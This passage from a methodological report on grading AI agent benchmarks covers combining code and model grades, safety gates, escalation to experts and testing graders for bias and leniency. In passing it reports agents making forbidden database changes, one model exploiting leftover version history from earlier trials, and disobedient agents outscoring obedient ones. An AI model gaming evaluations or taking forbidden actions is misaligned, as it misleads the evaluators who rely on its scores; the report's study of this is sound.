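The weaker models passed these trials even though the transcript showed the tool call that changed the database. They did not recognize the change as forbidden, even when they were given the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, caught every forbidden change when it had the policy, but it also marked most of the correct trials as failures. Using a stronger model and giving it the policy made the grading stricter but no better at telling correct trials from incorrect ones.

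However, the comparison favors the simple rule, because the benchmark's answer key tells it whether a change should happen in each task. The model graders had to work this out from the conversation, which is the hard part. The result is good evidence for using code when the builder knows the expected answer in advance, but it doesn't show that a simple rule could replace a model grader when nobody has prepared an answer.

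The rule also misses most errors in the details. The annotators found 53 trials in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database, and the rule caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, a change was due and did occur, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. On the retailer's tasks, the rule would pass a $600 refund issued in place of a $60 one, so the retailer still needs its full database check.

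The mix of tasks determines how much these false passes inflate a score. In the 540 trials that Im ran without added safeguards, the agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of the airline trials and 0.8% of the retail trials, as counted by the simple rule. The airline tasks contain many requests that the agent should refuse. A model grader that cannot recognise a wrongful refund will inflate scores most in a benchmark where many customers are ineligible for refunds.

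Missing evidence did cause a different failure in the same study. In some of the other trials, Im had a model check each database change before it went through. One agent tried to make a legitimate change to an order, but the checking model rejected it five times because it found no confirmation of the order's status. The status was at character 950 of a tool result, and the software had cut the text off at character 800. The agent never made the change, so the benchmark's code grader failed the trial, but the model grader passed it.

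These percentages would probably differ with other agents and graders. All the models came from one company, the comparison of forbidden changes used only 11 trials, and the second annotator worked for the same company as Im. The direction of the errors is more credible than their size, since Advani also found that model graders struggled to recognise failed trials on this benchmark.

### Telling an error from a difference in standards

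A disagreement is most clearly a grader's error when the graders answer the same question from the same evidence and the experts agree with each other. In *PAST-Bench* (2026), which meets these conditions, two people scored 48 samples of agent work using the same rubric and evidence as the model grader. Their scores were within 0.25 of each other on 97.9% of the samples. The model grader's score was within 0.25 of their average on only 68.8%, and most of that extra disagreement is the model grader's error.

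Graders of different types can also agree closely. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a model grader and a human reached the same verdict on 96% of 941 rubric decisions, and two runs of the grader disagreed with each other about as often as the grader disagreed with the human. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark on responding to computer break-ins, compared three model graders with a security expert who used the same rubric. The models' scores were within one point of the expert's on 98% of checkpoints, and the models were slightly stricter. A detailed rubric probably helps, but SecRespond also used much stronger models than Im's main grader, which may explain some of the agreement.

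When experts disagree among themselves, their labels are a weak basis for judging other graders. Im's two annotators at first agreed on whether the agent had complied with the policy in only 65% of the trials. They met, agreed to judge compliance by the final state, and labelled the trials again, which raised agreement to 74%. None of the four graders that Im compared on this question did better than labelling every trial compliant. Replacing the model grader would be premature here, because the question itself needs more work.

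The hardest case is a standard that the experts apply but the task never stated. Anthropic advises that a task description should mention everything the graders check, so a builder following that advice would either tell the agent about the standard or leave it out of the score. Lu and colleagues instead give agents general guidelines for the project and expect them to infer the rest, as a human contributor would. This is more realistic, but an agent could then fail because it guessed a convention wrongly, even though its patch works. A benchmark that includes such standards should report results on them separately from whether the patch works, so that readers can tell the two kinds of failure apart.

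The retailer could see all of these disagreements in its refund trials:

| Disagreement | Explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The code grader passes a refund to an unverified customer, and the model grader fails the trial | Both are right, because only the model grader checks identity | Keep both criteria |
| The database shows no refund, but the model grader accepts the agent's claim to have issued one | The model grader has given a false pass on its own criterion | Review other trials where the agent claimed a refund that the database lacks |
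| An expert objects that the agent asked for the same order number four times, though the trial meets every criterion | The rubric has no criterion for needless repetition | Decide whether it matters, and if so add a criterion and tell the agent |
| Two experts disagree about whether the agent's explanation matched the policy | The criterion or the policy is unclear | Settle the wording before judging the model grader on it |

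The retailer can check all 1,000 trials for the disagreements in the first two rows, but it can find those in the last two rows only in the 100 trials that experts review.

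## Combining several grades into one task score

The way to combine several graders' grades for a trial depends on whether the graders assess different requirements or the same one. The retailer's code and model graders check different requirements, so their grades need importance weights, which reflect how much each requirement matters. If two model graders both judge whether the agent's explanation matched the policy, their verdicts need reliability weights, which reflect how far to trust each grader.

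### Rules for grades on different requirements

Anthropic mentions three ways to score a task: every grader must pass it, a weighted total must reach a threshold, or a mix of the two. The table lists these and the other common rules. Each g is a grade from 0 to 1, the weights w add up to 1, τ is a threshold, and G is 1 if the agent met an essential requirement and 0 if it did not.

| Rule | Score S |
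|---|---|
| All must pass | S = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ, where each g is 0 or 1 |
| Weighted sum | S = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ |
| Weighted sum with a threshold | Pass if w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ ≥ τ |
| Gate plus weighted sum | S = G × (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) |
| Escalation | The graders' verdict if they agree, otherwise an expert's |
| Separate scores | No total; report g₁, g₂, …, gₙ side by side |

Requiring every grade to be a pass suits tasks that a single failure spoils, but false fails accumulate. If a model grader wrongly fails 5% of good work on each criterion, and its mistakes are independent, a perfect trial passes all four criteria only 81% of the time (0.95⁴) and all nine only 63% of the time when there are nine. A strict benchmark with many model-graded criteria can therefore make a good agent look mediocre.

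A weighted sum gives partial credit, which helps to distinguish between agents that rarely complete a whole task. But readers can't tell from a score of 0.7 which 30% is missing, and it could be the most important part.

A score can also contain weights that nobody chose. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 200 office, coding and research tasks taken from real user sessions. Its code score is the share of checks that the agent's work passes, with every check counting equally, and 38% of the checks only test whether a file or folder exists. With this kind of scoring, a builder who splits one requirement into three checks triples its weight, a problem that explicit weights avoid.

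The builder also needs a rule for missing grades. DuMateBench gives a criterion zero if the model grader cannot assess it or the file is missing. This can lower an agent's score because of a fault in the grading software, such as the one that kept charts from reaching the grader in Shi and colleagues' memo test. Dropping the criterion and rescaling the other weights carries a worse risk, because an agent could raise its score by submitting a file that the grader cannot open.

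### How three benchmarks set the weights

In OmniStepBench, Liu and colleagues use a weighted sum for the 35 tasks (of 233) that have both kinds of grader:

score = w_auto × s_auto + w_judge × s_judge, where w_auto + w_judge = 1

Here s_auto is the code grader's score and s_judge is the model grader's. The weights are fixed in advance, so nobody can adjust them afterwards to favour a particular agent. However, Liu and colleagues do not publish the weights, so readers cannot judge whether the split is sensible.

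Their audit of suspicious scores then works as a gate:

audited score = (1 − h) × score

The value of h is 1 if a second model confirms that the evidence does not support the credit, and 0 otherwise. Because h applies to the combined score, a hybrid task that fails the audit also loses any points the code grader awarded.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowU-Bench*, test phone agents on requests such as "order lunch for me today", where the agent has to work out what the user likes. Their formula has the same form, with a weight λ that varies from task to task:

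S = λ × S_rule + (1 − λ) × S_llm

They set λ, which multiplies the code score, to 1 if code can decide the whole task and to 0 if only the model grader can. For personalized tasks, they write that λ is proportional to the share of requirements that depend on the user's preferences, and also that more such requirements give the model grader more weight. These statements conflict, because a higher λ gives more weight to the code score. Presumably 1 − λ rises with that share instead. Either way, it is sensible to tie the weights to the content of each task.

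Chen and colleagues compared their scores with the average ratings of four human experts on 26 trials. The combined score was closer to the experts' ratings than the code score alone. This is evidence for adding a model grader, but it doesn't show that the values of λ are right, because the comparison didn't include other values.

In KnowU-Bench, the weights matter less than they appear to, because a task counts as a success only if S exceeds 0.99. With λ at 0.5, both grades would have to exceed 0.98, so the rule is almost the same as requiring both graders to pass the work. Chen and colleagues also report the average score on personalized tasks, which can rank models differently. On the hard personalized tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview satisfied more of the requirements, with an average score of 0.75 against 0.57 for Seed 2.0 Pro, but Seed satisfied all of them more often, with a success rate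 of 27.9% against 20.9%. Which model is better depends on whether a nearly correct result, such as a lunch order with a small mistake, is useful to the user.

For almost every task, DuMateBench gives the code score a weight of 0.3 and the model grader's score a weight of 0.7. Niu and colleagues publish both scores as well as the total, so readers can recalculate the results with other weights.

### Why essential requirements need a gate

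Suppose the retailer graded its trials on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.5 for code, 0.3 for the model grader and 0.2 for the expert, and passed any trial that scored at least 0.7. In one of the 100 trials with an expert grade, the agent refunds a customer whose identity it never verified. The code grader gives 0.6, the expert gives 0.8, and the model grader gives 0.95 because identity accounts for only 5% of its rubric. The total is

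0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.745

and the trial passes.

Raising the weight on identity is only a limited solution. A trial that fails a requirement of weight w and passes everything else scores 1 − w, which is below 0.7 only if w is more than 0.3. Since the weights add up to 1, at most three requirements can be this heavy, and three would leave less than a tenth of the weight for everything else. If a benchmark has four essential requirements, weights alone cannot ensure that failing any one of them brings the score below 0.7.

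A gate can reduce the whole score to 0 when the agent fails an essential requirement. If G is 0 whenever the agent refunds an unverified customer, the score for this trial is 0 × 0.745 = 0. The retailer can add a gate for each essential requirement.

Another flaw in the retailer's weights is that only 100 trials have an expert grade. For the other 900, the retailer would have to rescale the weights to 0.625 for code and 0.375 for the model grader. Without an expert grade, the same trial would score 0.731, so its score would depend on whether it was selected for expert grading. The retailer should keep expert grades out of the task scores and use them separately to correct the benchmark's overall average.

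Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, apply a gate to 300 varied agent tasks:

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Completion is the weighted share of the rubric that the agent satisfied, and robustness measures how well it recovered from tool errors that the researchers injected. Safety is 1, or 0 if the agent takes a forbidden action, such as emailing someone the task did not authorise it to contact. *ClawTrack* (2026) uses the same structure and weights, on the grounds that safety is not negotiable when agents do real work and that completing the task matters more than recovering from errors.

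Gates are also useful when one quality has no value without another. In *AutoLab* (2026), which tests agents on research and engineering, a submission that fails the correctness check gets zero however fast it runs. A weighted sum would give points to a fast program that produces wrong answers.

An all-or-nothing gate treats minor and severe violations alike. Ye and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that one forbidden irreversible action makes an agent unfit for deployment. They also record the type of each violation, so anyone who disagrees can apply milder penalties without rerunning the agents. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) instead multiplies task completion by a graded safety score, which averages the agent's compliance in tool use, resource access and information handling. If these three counted equally, an agent that completed the task but failed entirely, and only,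 on information handling would keep two thirds of its points. That may be fair for a small lapse but is far too generous for an agent that leaks a customer's bank details.

A gate can erase a whole score, so its grader has to be accurate. Ye and colleagues use only code to grade theirs. When they tested a model grader on the same violations, it missed 12 of 27, even with the full transcript and the source code of the checks. When they also gave it the audit logs, it still missed those 12 and added two false alarms.

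The retailer's identity gate has to rely on a model grader, so a person should check every trial that fails it. This catches false fails but not violations the model grader misses, which the retailer will find only among the trials that experts review.

### Stated weights and effective weights

A weight of 0.5 does not guarantee that a grade has half of the influence on the ranking. Suppose a benchmark gives code and model grades equal weights. Across the agents tested, the code scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, while the model grader's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05 because it gives every agent a similar mark. If the two sets of scores are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is

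(0.5 × 0.20)² + (0.5 × 0.05)² = 0.0100 + 0.0006 = 0.0106

Code supplies 0.0100 of this, or 94%. The benchmark's stated weights are equal, but its ranking is almost entirely a ranking by code.

When the scores are correlated, part of the variance comes from both graders at once. One common way to divide it is to give each grader half of the shared part. Code's contribution is then

w_c²σ_c² + w_c w_m r σ_c σ_m

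where w_c and w_m are the two weights, σ_c and σ_m are the standard deviations and r is the correlation. Dividing this by the variance of the total gives code's effective weight.

A grader's stated and effective weights can also be close. DuMateBench gives code a stated weight of 30%. In the results Niu and colleagues published for 20 combinations of agent software and language model, the standard deviation is 0.071 for the code scores and 0.065 for the model grader's scores, and the correlation between the two is 0.89. Code therefore supplies about 31% of the variance in the total score.

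In Claw-Eval's main experiment, by contrast, robustness had a stated weight of 20% but did not measure how well any agent recovers from errors. Ye and colleagues injected no errors in that experiment, and their formula sets robustness to 1 when a trial contains no injected errors, so every trial without a safety violation received the full 0.2. This also made the benchmark easier to pass, because a safe agent could reach the required score of 0.75 with a completion score of just under 0.69.

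Ye and colleagues varied the weight on completion from 0.5 to 1 and found that the ranking by average score hardly changed. The Kendall correlation with the original ranking, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, never fell below 0.93. But when robustness is the same in every safe trial, changing its weight can barely change the order, so the result does not show that the ranking would be equally stable in a test with injected errors.

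It is rarely a good idea to equalise the influence of two grades automatically by making each weight inversely proportional to that grade's standard deviation. In the example with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.05, this would give weights of 0.2 for code and 0.8 for the model grader. The model grader's scores may be close together because the agents are equally polite or because the grader is too lenient to tell them apart, and in either case a larger weight would mostly amplify noise. The weights would also change whenever someone added an agent to the comparison. It is better to keep the stated weights, publish the effective ones next to them, and find out why a grade varies so little.

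### When the weights decide the winner

Suppose agent X scores 0.80 on code and 0.60 from the model grader, while agent Y scores 0.70 and 0.75. With equal weights, Y leads by 0.725 to 0.70. If w is the weight on code, X leads when

0.80w + 0.60(1 − w) > 0.70w + 0.75(1 − w)

which simplifies to w > 0.6. In general, the crossing point is Y's lead on the model grade divided by the sum of the two leads, here 0.15 / (0.10 + 0.15). If one agent leads on both grades, there is no crossing point and no choice of weights can reverse the order.

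Benchmark reports should include these crossing points, because they show which results depend on the builder's values. In DuMateBench, two of the agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro are close:

| Agent | Code score | Model grader's score | Total at 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.837 | 0.792 | 0.805 |
| OpenCode | 0.872 | 0.772 | 0.802 |

OpenCode would overtake Claude Code if the code grader's weight rose from 30% to more than 36%. Few people could defend one of these weights over the other, so it is sensible to conclude that the benchmark does not separate the two agents. DuMate, the agent whose user sessions supplied the tasks, has a much safer lead. It has the best score from both graders with three of the four language models, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro it would lose first place to OpenCode only if the code grader's weight exceeded 85%.

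Thresholds can change rankings too. Ye and colleagues ranked 14 models by how many tasks they passed on all three attempts. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80 left the ranking much the same (Kendall correlation 0.93), but raising it to 0.90 lowered the correlation to 0.74, so roughly one pair of models in eight swapped order.

Publishing the separate scores lets readers apply their own weights and shows why an agent failed. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. It counts a trial as a success only if the agent reaches every goal without breaking any safety constraint, but it also reports how often the agent stayed safe and how often it stayed safe without finishing. Readers can therefore tell an overly cautious agent from one that takes dangerous shortcuts, even if both have the same success rate.

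Separate scores do not settle which agent to deploy, so whoever has to choose will end up weighting them. A benchmark builder should therefore publish a total score with its weights, the scores behind it, and the weights at which agents with close totals would swap ranks.

### Several graders on the same question

When several graders answer the same question, their weights should depend on how often each one is right. Suppose grader i is right with probability aᵢ, whether the work is good or bad. A pass is then aᵢ / (1 − aᵢ) times as likely for good work as for bad work, so it multiplies the odds that the work is good by that factor. A fail divides the odds by the same factor.

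If the graders' errors are independent, the factors multiply, which means that their logarithms add:

log-odds that the work is good = ln(p / (1 − p)) + Σ vᵢ × ln(aᵢ / (1 − aᵢ))

Here p is the share of good work before any grading, and vᵢ is +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. The reliability weight of each grader is therefore ln(aᵢ / (1 − aᵢ)):

| Accuracy | Factor applied to the odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
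| 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.85 |

If half of the work is good, the first term is zero and the verdict depends only on the graders. The two weaker graders have a combined weight of 2.23, so they cannot outweigh the best one even when they agree. In a simple majority vote, which counts every grader equally, they could overrule it, and the verdict would be right 92.1% of the time, compared with 95% for the best grader alone.

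The starting share p also matters. If 90% of the work is good, a fail from the grader with 0.80 accuracy still leaves a 69% chance that the work is good.

Most graders are not equally accurate on good and bad work. For these graders, a pass adds ln(sensitivity / (1 − specificity)) to the log-odds, and a fail adds ln((1 − sensitivity) / specificity). ShellBench's model grader has the 92% sensitivity and 84% specificity calculated earlier, so a pass adds 1.76 and a fail subtracts 2.36. A fail from this grader is therefore stronger evidence than a pass.

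The weights are only as reliable as the accuracy estimates used to compute them. If a grader is right on 95 of 100 expert-graded trials, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, which puts its weight between about 2.1 and 3.8. With a weight near 2.1, the two weaker graders could outvote it.

A more serious problem is that graders often make the same mistakes. Suppose a builder runs the grader with an accuracy of 0.80 three times, and the second and third runs always repeat the first verdict. It passes the work, and the grader with an accuracy of 0.95 fails it. The formula counts the three passes as independent evidence worth 3 × 1.39 = 4.16, which outweighs the fail and gives a 77% chance that the work is good. But the repeated runs added no information, so the three passes should count as one. That gives odds of 4 to 19, or a 17% chance that the work is good.

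Real model graders can come close to this extreme. In Im's study, GPT-4.1 mini nearly always gave the same verdict when it graded the same work again, and both it and the larger GPT-4.1 tended to miss forbidden database changes. Graders from different companies may share fewer errors, but a confident closing message from the agent could still mislead all of them.

Log-odds weights assume that graders err independently, so before using them, a builder should count how often the graders are wrong about the same expert-graded trials. Graders that nearly always err together should share a single vote. With more data, the builder can drop the independence assumption and measure how often each combination of verdicts occurs on good and bad work. Three pass/fail graders can produce eight combinations, though, so 100 expert-graded trials would leave some with hardly any data.

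Many builders avoid weights and use a simpler rule, such as accepting work only if all the graders pass it, or accepting it if any of them does. These rules make opposite errors. For three independent graders with accuracies of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70, the error rates are:

| Rule | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass | 0.3% | 46.8% |
| Majority | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Any pass is enough | 46.8% | 0.3% |
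| Log-odds weights, half of the work good | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Requiring every grader to pass the work makes sense when accepting bad work does much more harm than rejecting good work. Requiring only one pass makes sense for a first screening that a person will follow up. Both rules protect less when graders share errors, because a second grader that misses the same flaws will accept the bad work the first one accepted.

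The rule for combining grades can affect a score more than the choice of agent does. Of Im's 2,160 trials, 52.6% passed both the code grader and the model grader, and 96.4% passed at least one. Im's human labels imply that the agents handled the request correctly in about 58% of trials. Requiring both passes came much closer to that figure because nearly all the model grader's errors were false passes. With a grader that was too strict, requiring both could have been the less accurate rule.

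### Sending disagreements to an expert

Testing organisations faced this problem long before language models could grade. ETS, which develops the GRE graduate admissions test, built e-rater, a program that scores essays by looking for patterns typical of better writing. ETS considered two ways to use it. In contributory scoring, the program's score counts towards the grade along with a human reader's. In check scoring, as Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe it, the human score stands unless the program's score differs too much from it. If it does, a second person reads the essay, and the grade is the average of the two human scores.

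*E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) reports a test of both methods on 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. Each person's score from one sitting, based on at least four human ratings, was the reference. The table shows the share of people whose score from the other sitting was close to the reference.

| Readers of each essay in the other sitting | Within half a point | Within one point |
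|---|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One person, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two people | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One person and e-rater, both contributing | 77.7% | 94.2% |

With the check, only about 15% of essays needed a second human reading. On the half-point measure, this still achieved 70% of the improvement from having a second reader for every essay. Counting e-rater's score toward the grade worked slightly better than using two human readers.

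ETS later moved towards contributory scoring, in which the computer's score counts towards the grade. *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman, 2017) made an empirical case for replacing the check then in use. According to PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, a guide for test-takers, the GRE averages the human and computer scores if they closely agree, and otherwise brings in a second person and averages the two human scores. This combines contribution with escalation, since the computer's score is included only when it is close to the first person's.

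The precedent supports escalation more clearly than averaging in a model grader's score. E-rater was trained on thousands of essays scored by people. Its scores agreed with a human reader's about as often as two readers agreed with each other on one of the two essay types, and slightly less often on the other. A lenient model grader would raise every agent's average. Monaghan and Bridgeman also accepted that clever nonsense could fool a scoring program, and relied on the human reader to catch it. Under check scoring, the program's errors never enter the grade directly, though they affect which essays get a second reading.

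An agent benchmark cannot copy this arrangement exactly, because a person read every GRE essay, while the retailer's experts read one trial in ten. The retailer could instead run two model graders on every trial and send any trial they disagree on to an expert. If the graders disagreed on 15% of the 1,000 trials, the experts would need 25 hours at ten minutes a trial. If they disagreed on 44%, as Im's code and model graders did, the experts would need 73 hours. Grading every trial would take the experts 167 hours.

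Escalation also does not correct errors that both graders make, so it is worth sending experts a random selection of the trials on which the graders agree. The retailer's random sample of 100 already includes some of these. The retailer should record the conflict trials separately so that this sample stays random.

If experts review only the fails, their corrections can raise an agent's score but never lower it. Escalating all conflicts between graders to the experts avoids this bias, because they can then overturn passes as well as fails.

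### The rule for the refund trials

The retailer considers all of its code and model criteria essential, so a trial passes only if it passes both graders:

task score = code verdict × model verdict

Each verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the task scores 1 only if both graders pass it. A refund of the right amount to an unverified customer scores 0, and so does a polite conversation that ends with the wrong refund. Because the graders check different requirements, this rule reflects what the retailer values and doesn't depend on how accurate either grader is.

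The retailer also reports how many trials passed each grader and how many failed on identity. An agent that fails because it skips identity checks would get the same combined score as one that gets the amounts wrong, but the two need different fixes.

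## Testing each grader for faults before release

The retailer fails any trial that either grader rejects, so a fault in one grader directly affects the agent's score. Builders can find many such faults by testing each grader on work whose correct grade they already know. Testing before release is best, because a later correction changes scores that people have already compared and quoted.

### Code graders

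Four kinds of test submission find most faults in a code grader:

| Submission | Correct verdict | Fault if the verdict is wrong | How the fault shows in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reference solution | Pass | The task is impossible or the grader is misconfigured | Every agent gets zero on the task |
| Other valid solutions | Pass | The grader accepts only one form of the right answer | Good agents fail, though their transcripts look correct |
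| Nothing, or the starting files unchanged | Fail, unless doing nothing is correct | Inaction satisfies the checks | Even the weakest agents score well above zero |
| Work with one planted defect | Fail | The grader does not test for that defect | Agents score higher than experts think they deserve |

Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task, because a known working answer shows that the task is possible and that the graders accept it. If a frontier model fails every one of many trials, the task is more likely to be broken than the model incapable. The reference solution is also worth producing twice, since a task that involves randomness may give a different answer the second time.

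Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly, ambiguous instructions, and a grader that rejected "96.12" for having too few decimal places. After Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which it acts), the score rose to 95%. Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed, so some of the 53-point gain may come from the scaffold rather than fairer grading.

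Valid variants should include answers at the edge of what the instructions allow. In some tasks in METR's time-horizon benchmark, the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the tests required a higher one. A model that stopped at the target failed, while one that ignored the instruction and kept going could pass. This fault is worse than one that lowers every score equally, because it can rank a less obedient model higher. A test submission that scored exactly the target would have exposed it. For the Terminal-Bench task with the unstated file path, a correct script saved somewhere else would reveal the fault. The retailer should also test a refund request made on the last day the policy allows.

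Testing with an empty submission is useful for checking partial credit as well as passes. MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which agents build financial spreadsheets, gives points for many aspects of format and structure. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent that returned the starting workbook untouched would generally score around 50%. A reader who didn't know this could mistake a score of 60% for a decent result. The benchmark's pass rate avoids this problem because a workbook passes only if its final numbers are right.

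Testing the refund benchmark with an empty submission shows a gap in the rubric. When the policy forbids a refund, an agent that never replies leaves the database correct, so the code grader rightly passes it. The agent also makes no false claims, is never rude and refunds no unverified customer. It could fail only the criterion about the agent's reason, and that criterion does not cover an agent that gives no reason. The retailer should change the criterion to "The agent told the customer its decision and gave a reason that agrees with the policy".

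Defective submissions should contain one defect each, so that a wrong pass shows which check is missing. For a $60 refund, the retailer could test a refund of $600, a refund on the wrong order, the right refund issued twice, and the right refund with an unrelated change to another record. One submission should also make a check crash. Poeltl and colleagues describe a spreadsheet in which the agent's overall status cell showed "OK" unless a check read "FAIL". A broken check displayed an error instead, so the cell still showed "OK". A benchmark's own code can easily contain the same mistake.

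The builder should also submit the empty work right after a successful trial. If it passes when it should fail, the environment still contains the previous agent's work. Leftover files can help real agents too. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the version history from earlier trials.

Prepared submissions only reveal faults that somebody thought of, so the builder also has to read transcripts of failed trials. In one τ²-bench task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that got the customer a better result, and the grader failed it. The builder has to decide whether that should count as a failure, which depends on whether the airline would want its agent to use the loophole.

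### Model graders

A model grader needs testing on the same known cases as a code grader. It also needs tests that change an irrelevant detail and check that its verdict stays the same.

| What changes | Fault | How the fault shows in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the grader sees the same work again | Random variation | Scores move although the work has not changed |
| The order of two options | Position bias | The agent shown in the favoured position wins too often |
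| Length or format, with the same content | A preference for style | Wordy or neatly formatted agents rise |
| The wording of the grading prompt | Sensitivity to trivial edits | Scores from before and after an edit are not comparable |
| The grading model | A difference in severity, or favouritism | All scores shift, or one company's models rise |

#### Known cases

Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends testing a grader on known passes and failures of varying difficulty. Poeltl and colleagues tested MBABench-2.0's model grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, on known passes and failures for each of its 109 criteria. For each criterion, they made two versions of a correct workbook, one that clearly met the criterion and one with a violation that the task's author had inserted by hand. The grader judged each version three times. It was wrong on 1 of 327 verdicts on the clean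 versions and 11 of 327 on the defective ones.

The model grader did worse on real work. Experts graded 12 of the agents' attempts, and 1,152 of the grader's verdicts were compared with theirs. The grader had failed 1.8% of the criteria that the experts considered satisfied and passed 11.1% of those they considered violated. The second figure is more than three times the rate for planted violations, probably because agents make subtler mistakes than the ones people plant. Planted cases are good for finding criteria that a grader cannot handle at all, including ones that agents rarely violate, but they make the grader look more accurate than it is.

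Even the 1.8% error rate matters with 109 criteria. If the errors were independent, a flawless workbook would pass every criterion only about 14% of the time (0.9818¹⁰⁹). Poeltl and colleagues therefore allow a few violations at each of four levels of importance, which raises the figure to 94.6%. This also lets some workbooks with real violations pass, so they describe their pass rate as an upper bound on the share of acceptable work.

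#### Repeated grading

Repeating the grading shows how much of the error is random. In the test with planted violations, the grader was right all three times on 207 of the 218 workbooks and twice on another ten, so a majority vote would have been wrong on only one. Repeating the grading would have barely helped with Im's grader, which made the same mistakes each time.

Poeltl and colleagues also graded 90 real attempts three times each. Repeated scores for the same attempt had a standard deviation of 3.0 points out of 100, which is too large to reliably distinguish a workbook that scores 80 from one that scores 82. Averaged over 101 tasks, however, this random variation would shrink to about 0.3 points, so it has little effect on comparisons between agents.

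The builder should compare the grader's reasons as well as its verdicts when it grades the same trial more than once. *The Stability Trap* (2026) examined two human-resources applications and found that verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, while the reasons behind them could be unstable. If a grader fails the same refund trial once for rudeness and once for a missing identity check, its consistent verdict gives little reassurance.

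#### Order, length and format

The retailer's grader sees one trial at a time, so it has no options to swap. A benchmark that compares agents side by side should grade each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict reverses. Repeating the comparison in the same order does not replace this check. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found repeat reliability above 0.95 alongside severe position bias across 21 model graders and about 541,000 judgments.

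The main weakness of some other graders is format bias. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five models and found a position bias of no more than 0.04, but a format bias of between 0.10 and 0.76, mostly in favour of markdown over plain prose. Three of the models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Because the results differ so much between models, a builder cannot use them to predict which bias a new grader will have.

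The retailer can test for these biases by taking 30 trials and rewriting the agent's messages without changing any facts. One version could add polite filler, another could use bullet points, and a third could end more confidently, since Advani found that confident closing language raised grades. The rewrites must not change how well the agent meets a criterion. For example, a friendlier message might deserve a better grade for courtesy.

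#### The wording of the prompt

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made three small changes to grading prompts: typing errors, extra line breaks, and synonyms for some words. They then fitted a graded response model, a statistical model from educational testing. It gives each piece of work a hidden quality θ and estimates the chance of a score of at least k as

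1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

β_k is the quality at which that score becomes more likely than not, and α is how sharply the grader distinguishes work above that quality from work below it. Each prompt version gets its own α and β_k, but θ stays the same because the work has not changed.

Choi and colleagues accept a grader if its measurements vary by less than 10% between prompts and more than 70% of the variation in its estimates of quality reflects real differences in the work. They tested seven models as graders of four qualities in text summaries, and only nine of the 28 combinations met both conditions. GPT-4o passed on three qualities but was sensitive to the prompt's wording when it judged coherence. These models are now old and the cut-offs are conventions, but the test is inexpensive enough to repeat on any new grader.

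#### Severity and favouritism

Regrading the same attempts with a different model shows how much the scores depend on the choice of grading model. Poeltl and colleagues regraded 303 attempts with Fable 5.1, a stronger and more expensive model than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.90 and ranked the three agents in the same order, but Fable's scores were 1.9 points lower on average. When the two graders disagreed about a criterion, Fable was stricter 60% of the time.

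A stricter grader is not always more accurate, as Im's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. In MBABench-2.0, the expert comparison implies that Sol's false passes outnumbered its false fails, so some of Fable's extra objections were probably right. No experts settled the disagreements between the two graders, so the share of those objections that were right is unknown. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that a model's leaderboard rank does not predict how well it catches bad work.

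The same regrading tested whether the graders favoured related models. One of the agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, which comes from the same company as Sol, and another ran on Fable 5.1 itself. The Astra agent led the Fable agent by 11.28 points when Sol graded them and by 11.58 when Fable did. If either grader had favoured its relative, the lead should have been smaller under Fable. It was 0.30 points larger, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is good evidence against strong favouritism by these two graders, but it may not apply to others. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more capable models favoured their own work as much as less capable ones did, and sometimes more.

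A grader can also treat agents or conditions unequally for reasons unrelated to favouritism. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) examines a system that flags unsupported claims about nonexistent people, places and films. The system performed well overall (F1 of 0.916), but it wrongly flagged 2.6% of acceptable answers in one experimental condition and 33.3% in another. Another language model supplied the reference labels, so they contain some errors too. If two agents each did good work 80% of the time, and a grader caught all the bad work but wrongly flagged 2.6% of one agent's good work and 33.3% of the other's, the agents would score 78% and 53%. A builder should therefore measure error rates separately for each agent in a comparison.

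#### Google's audit guidance

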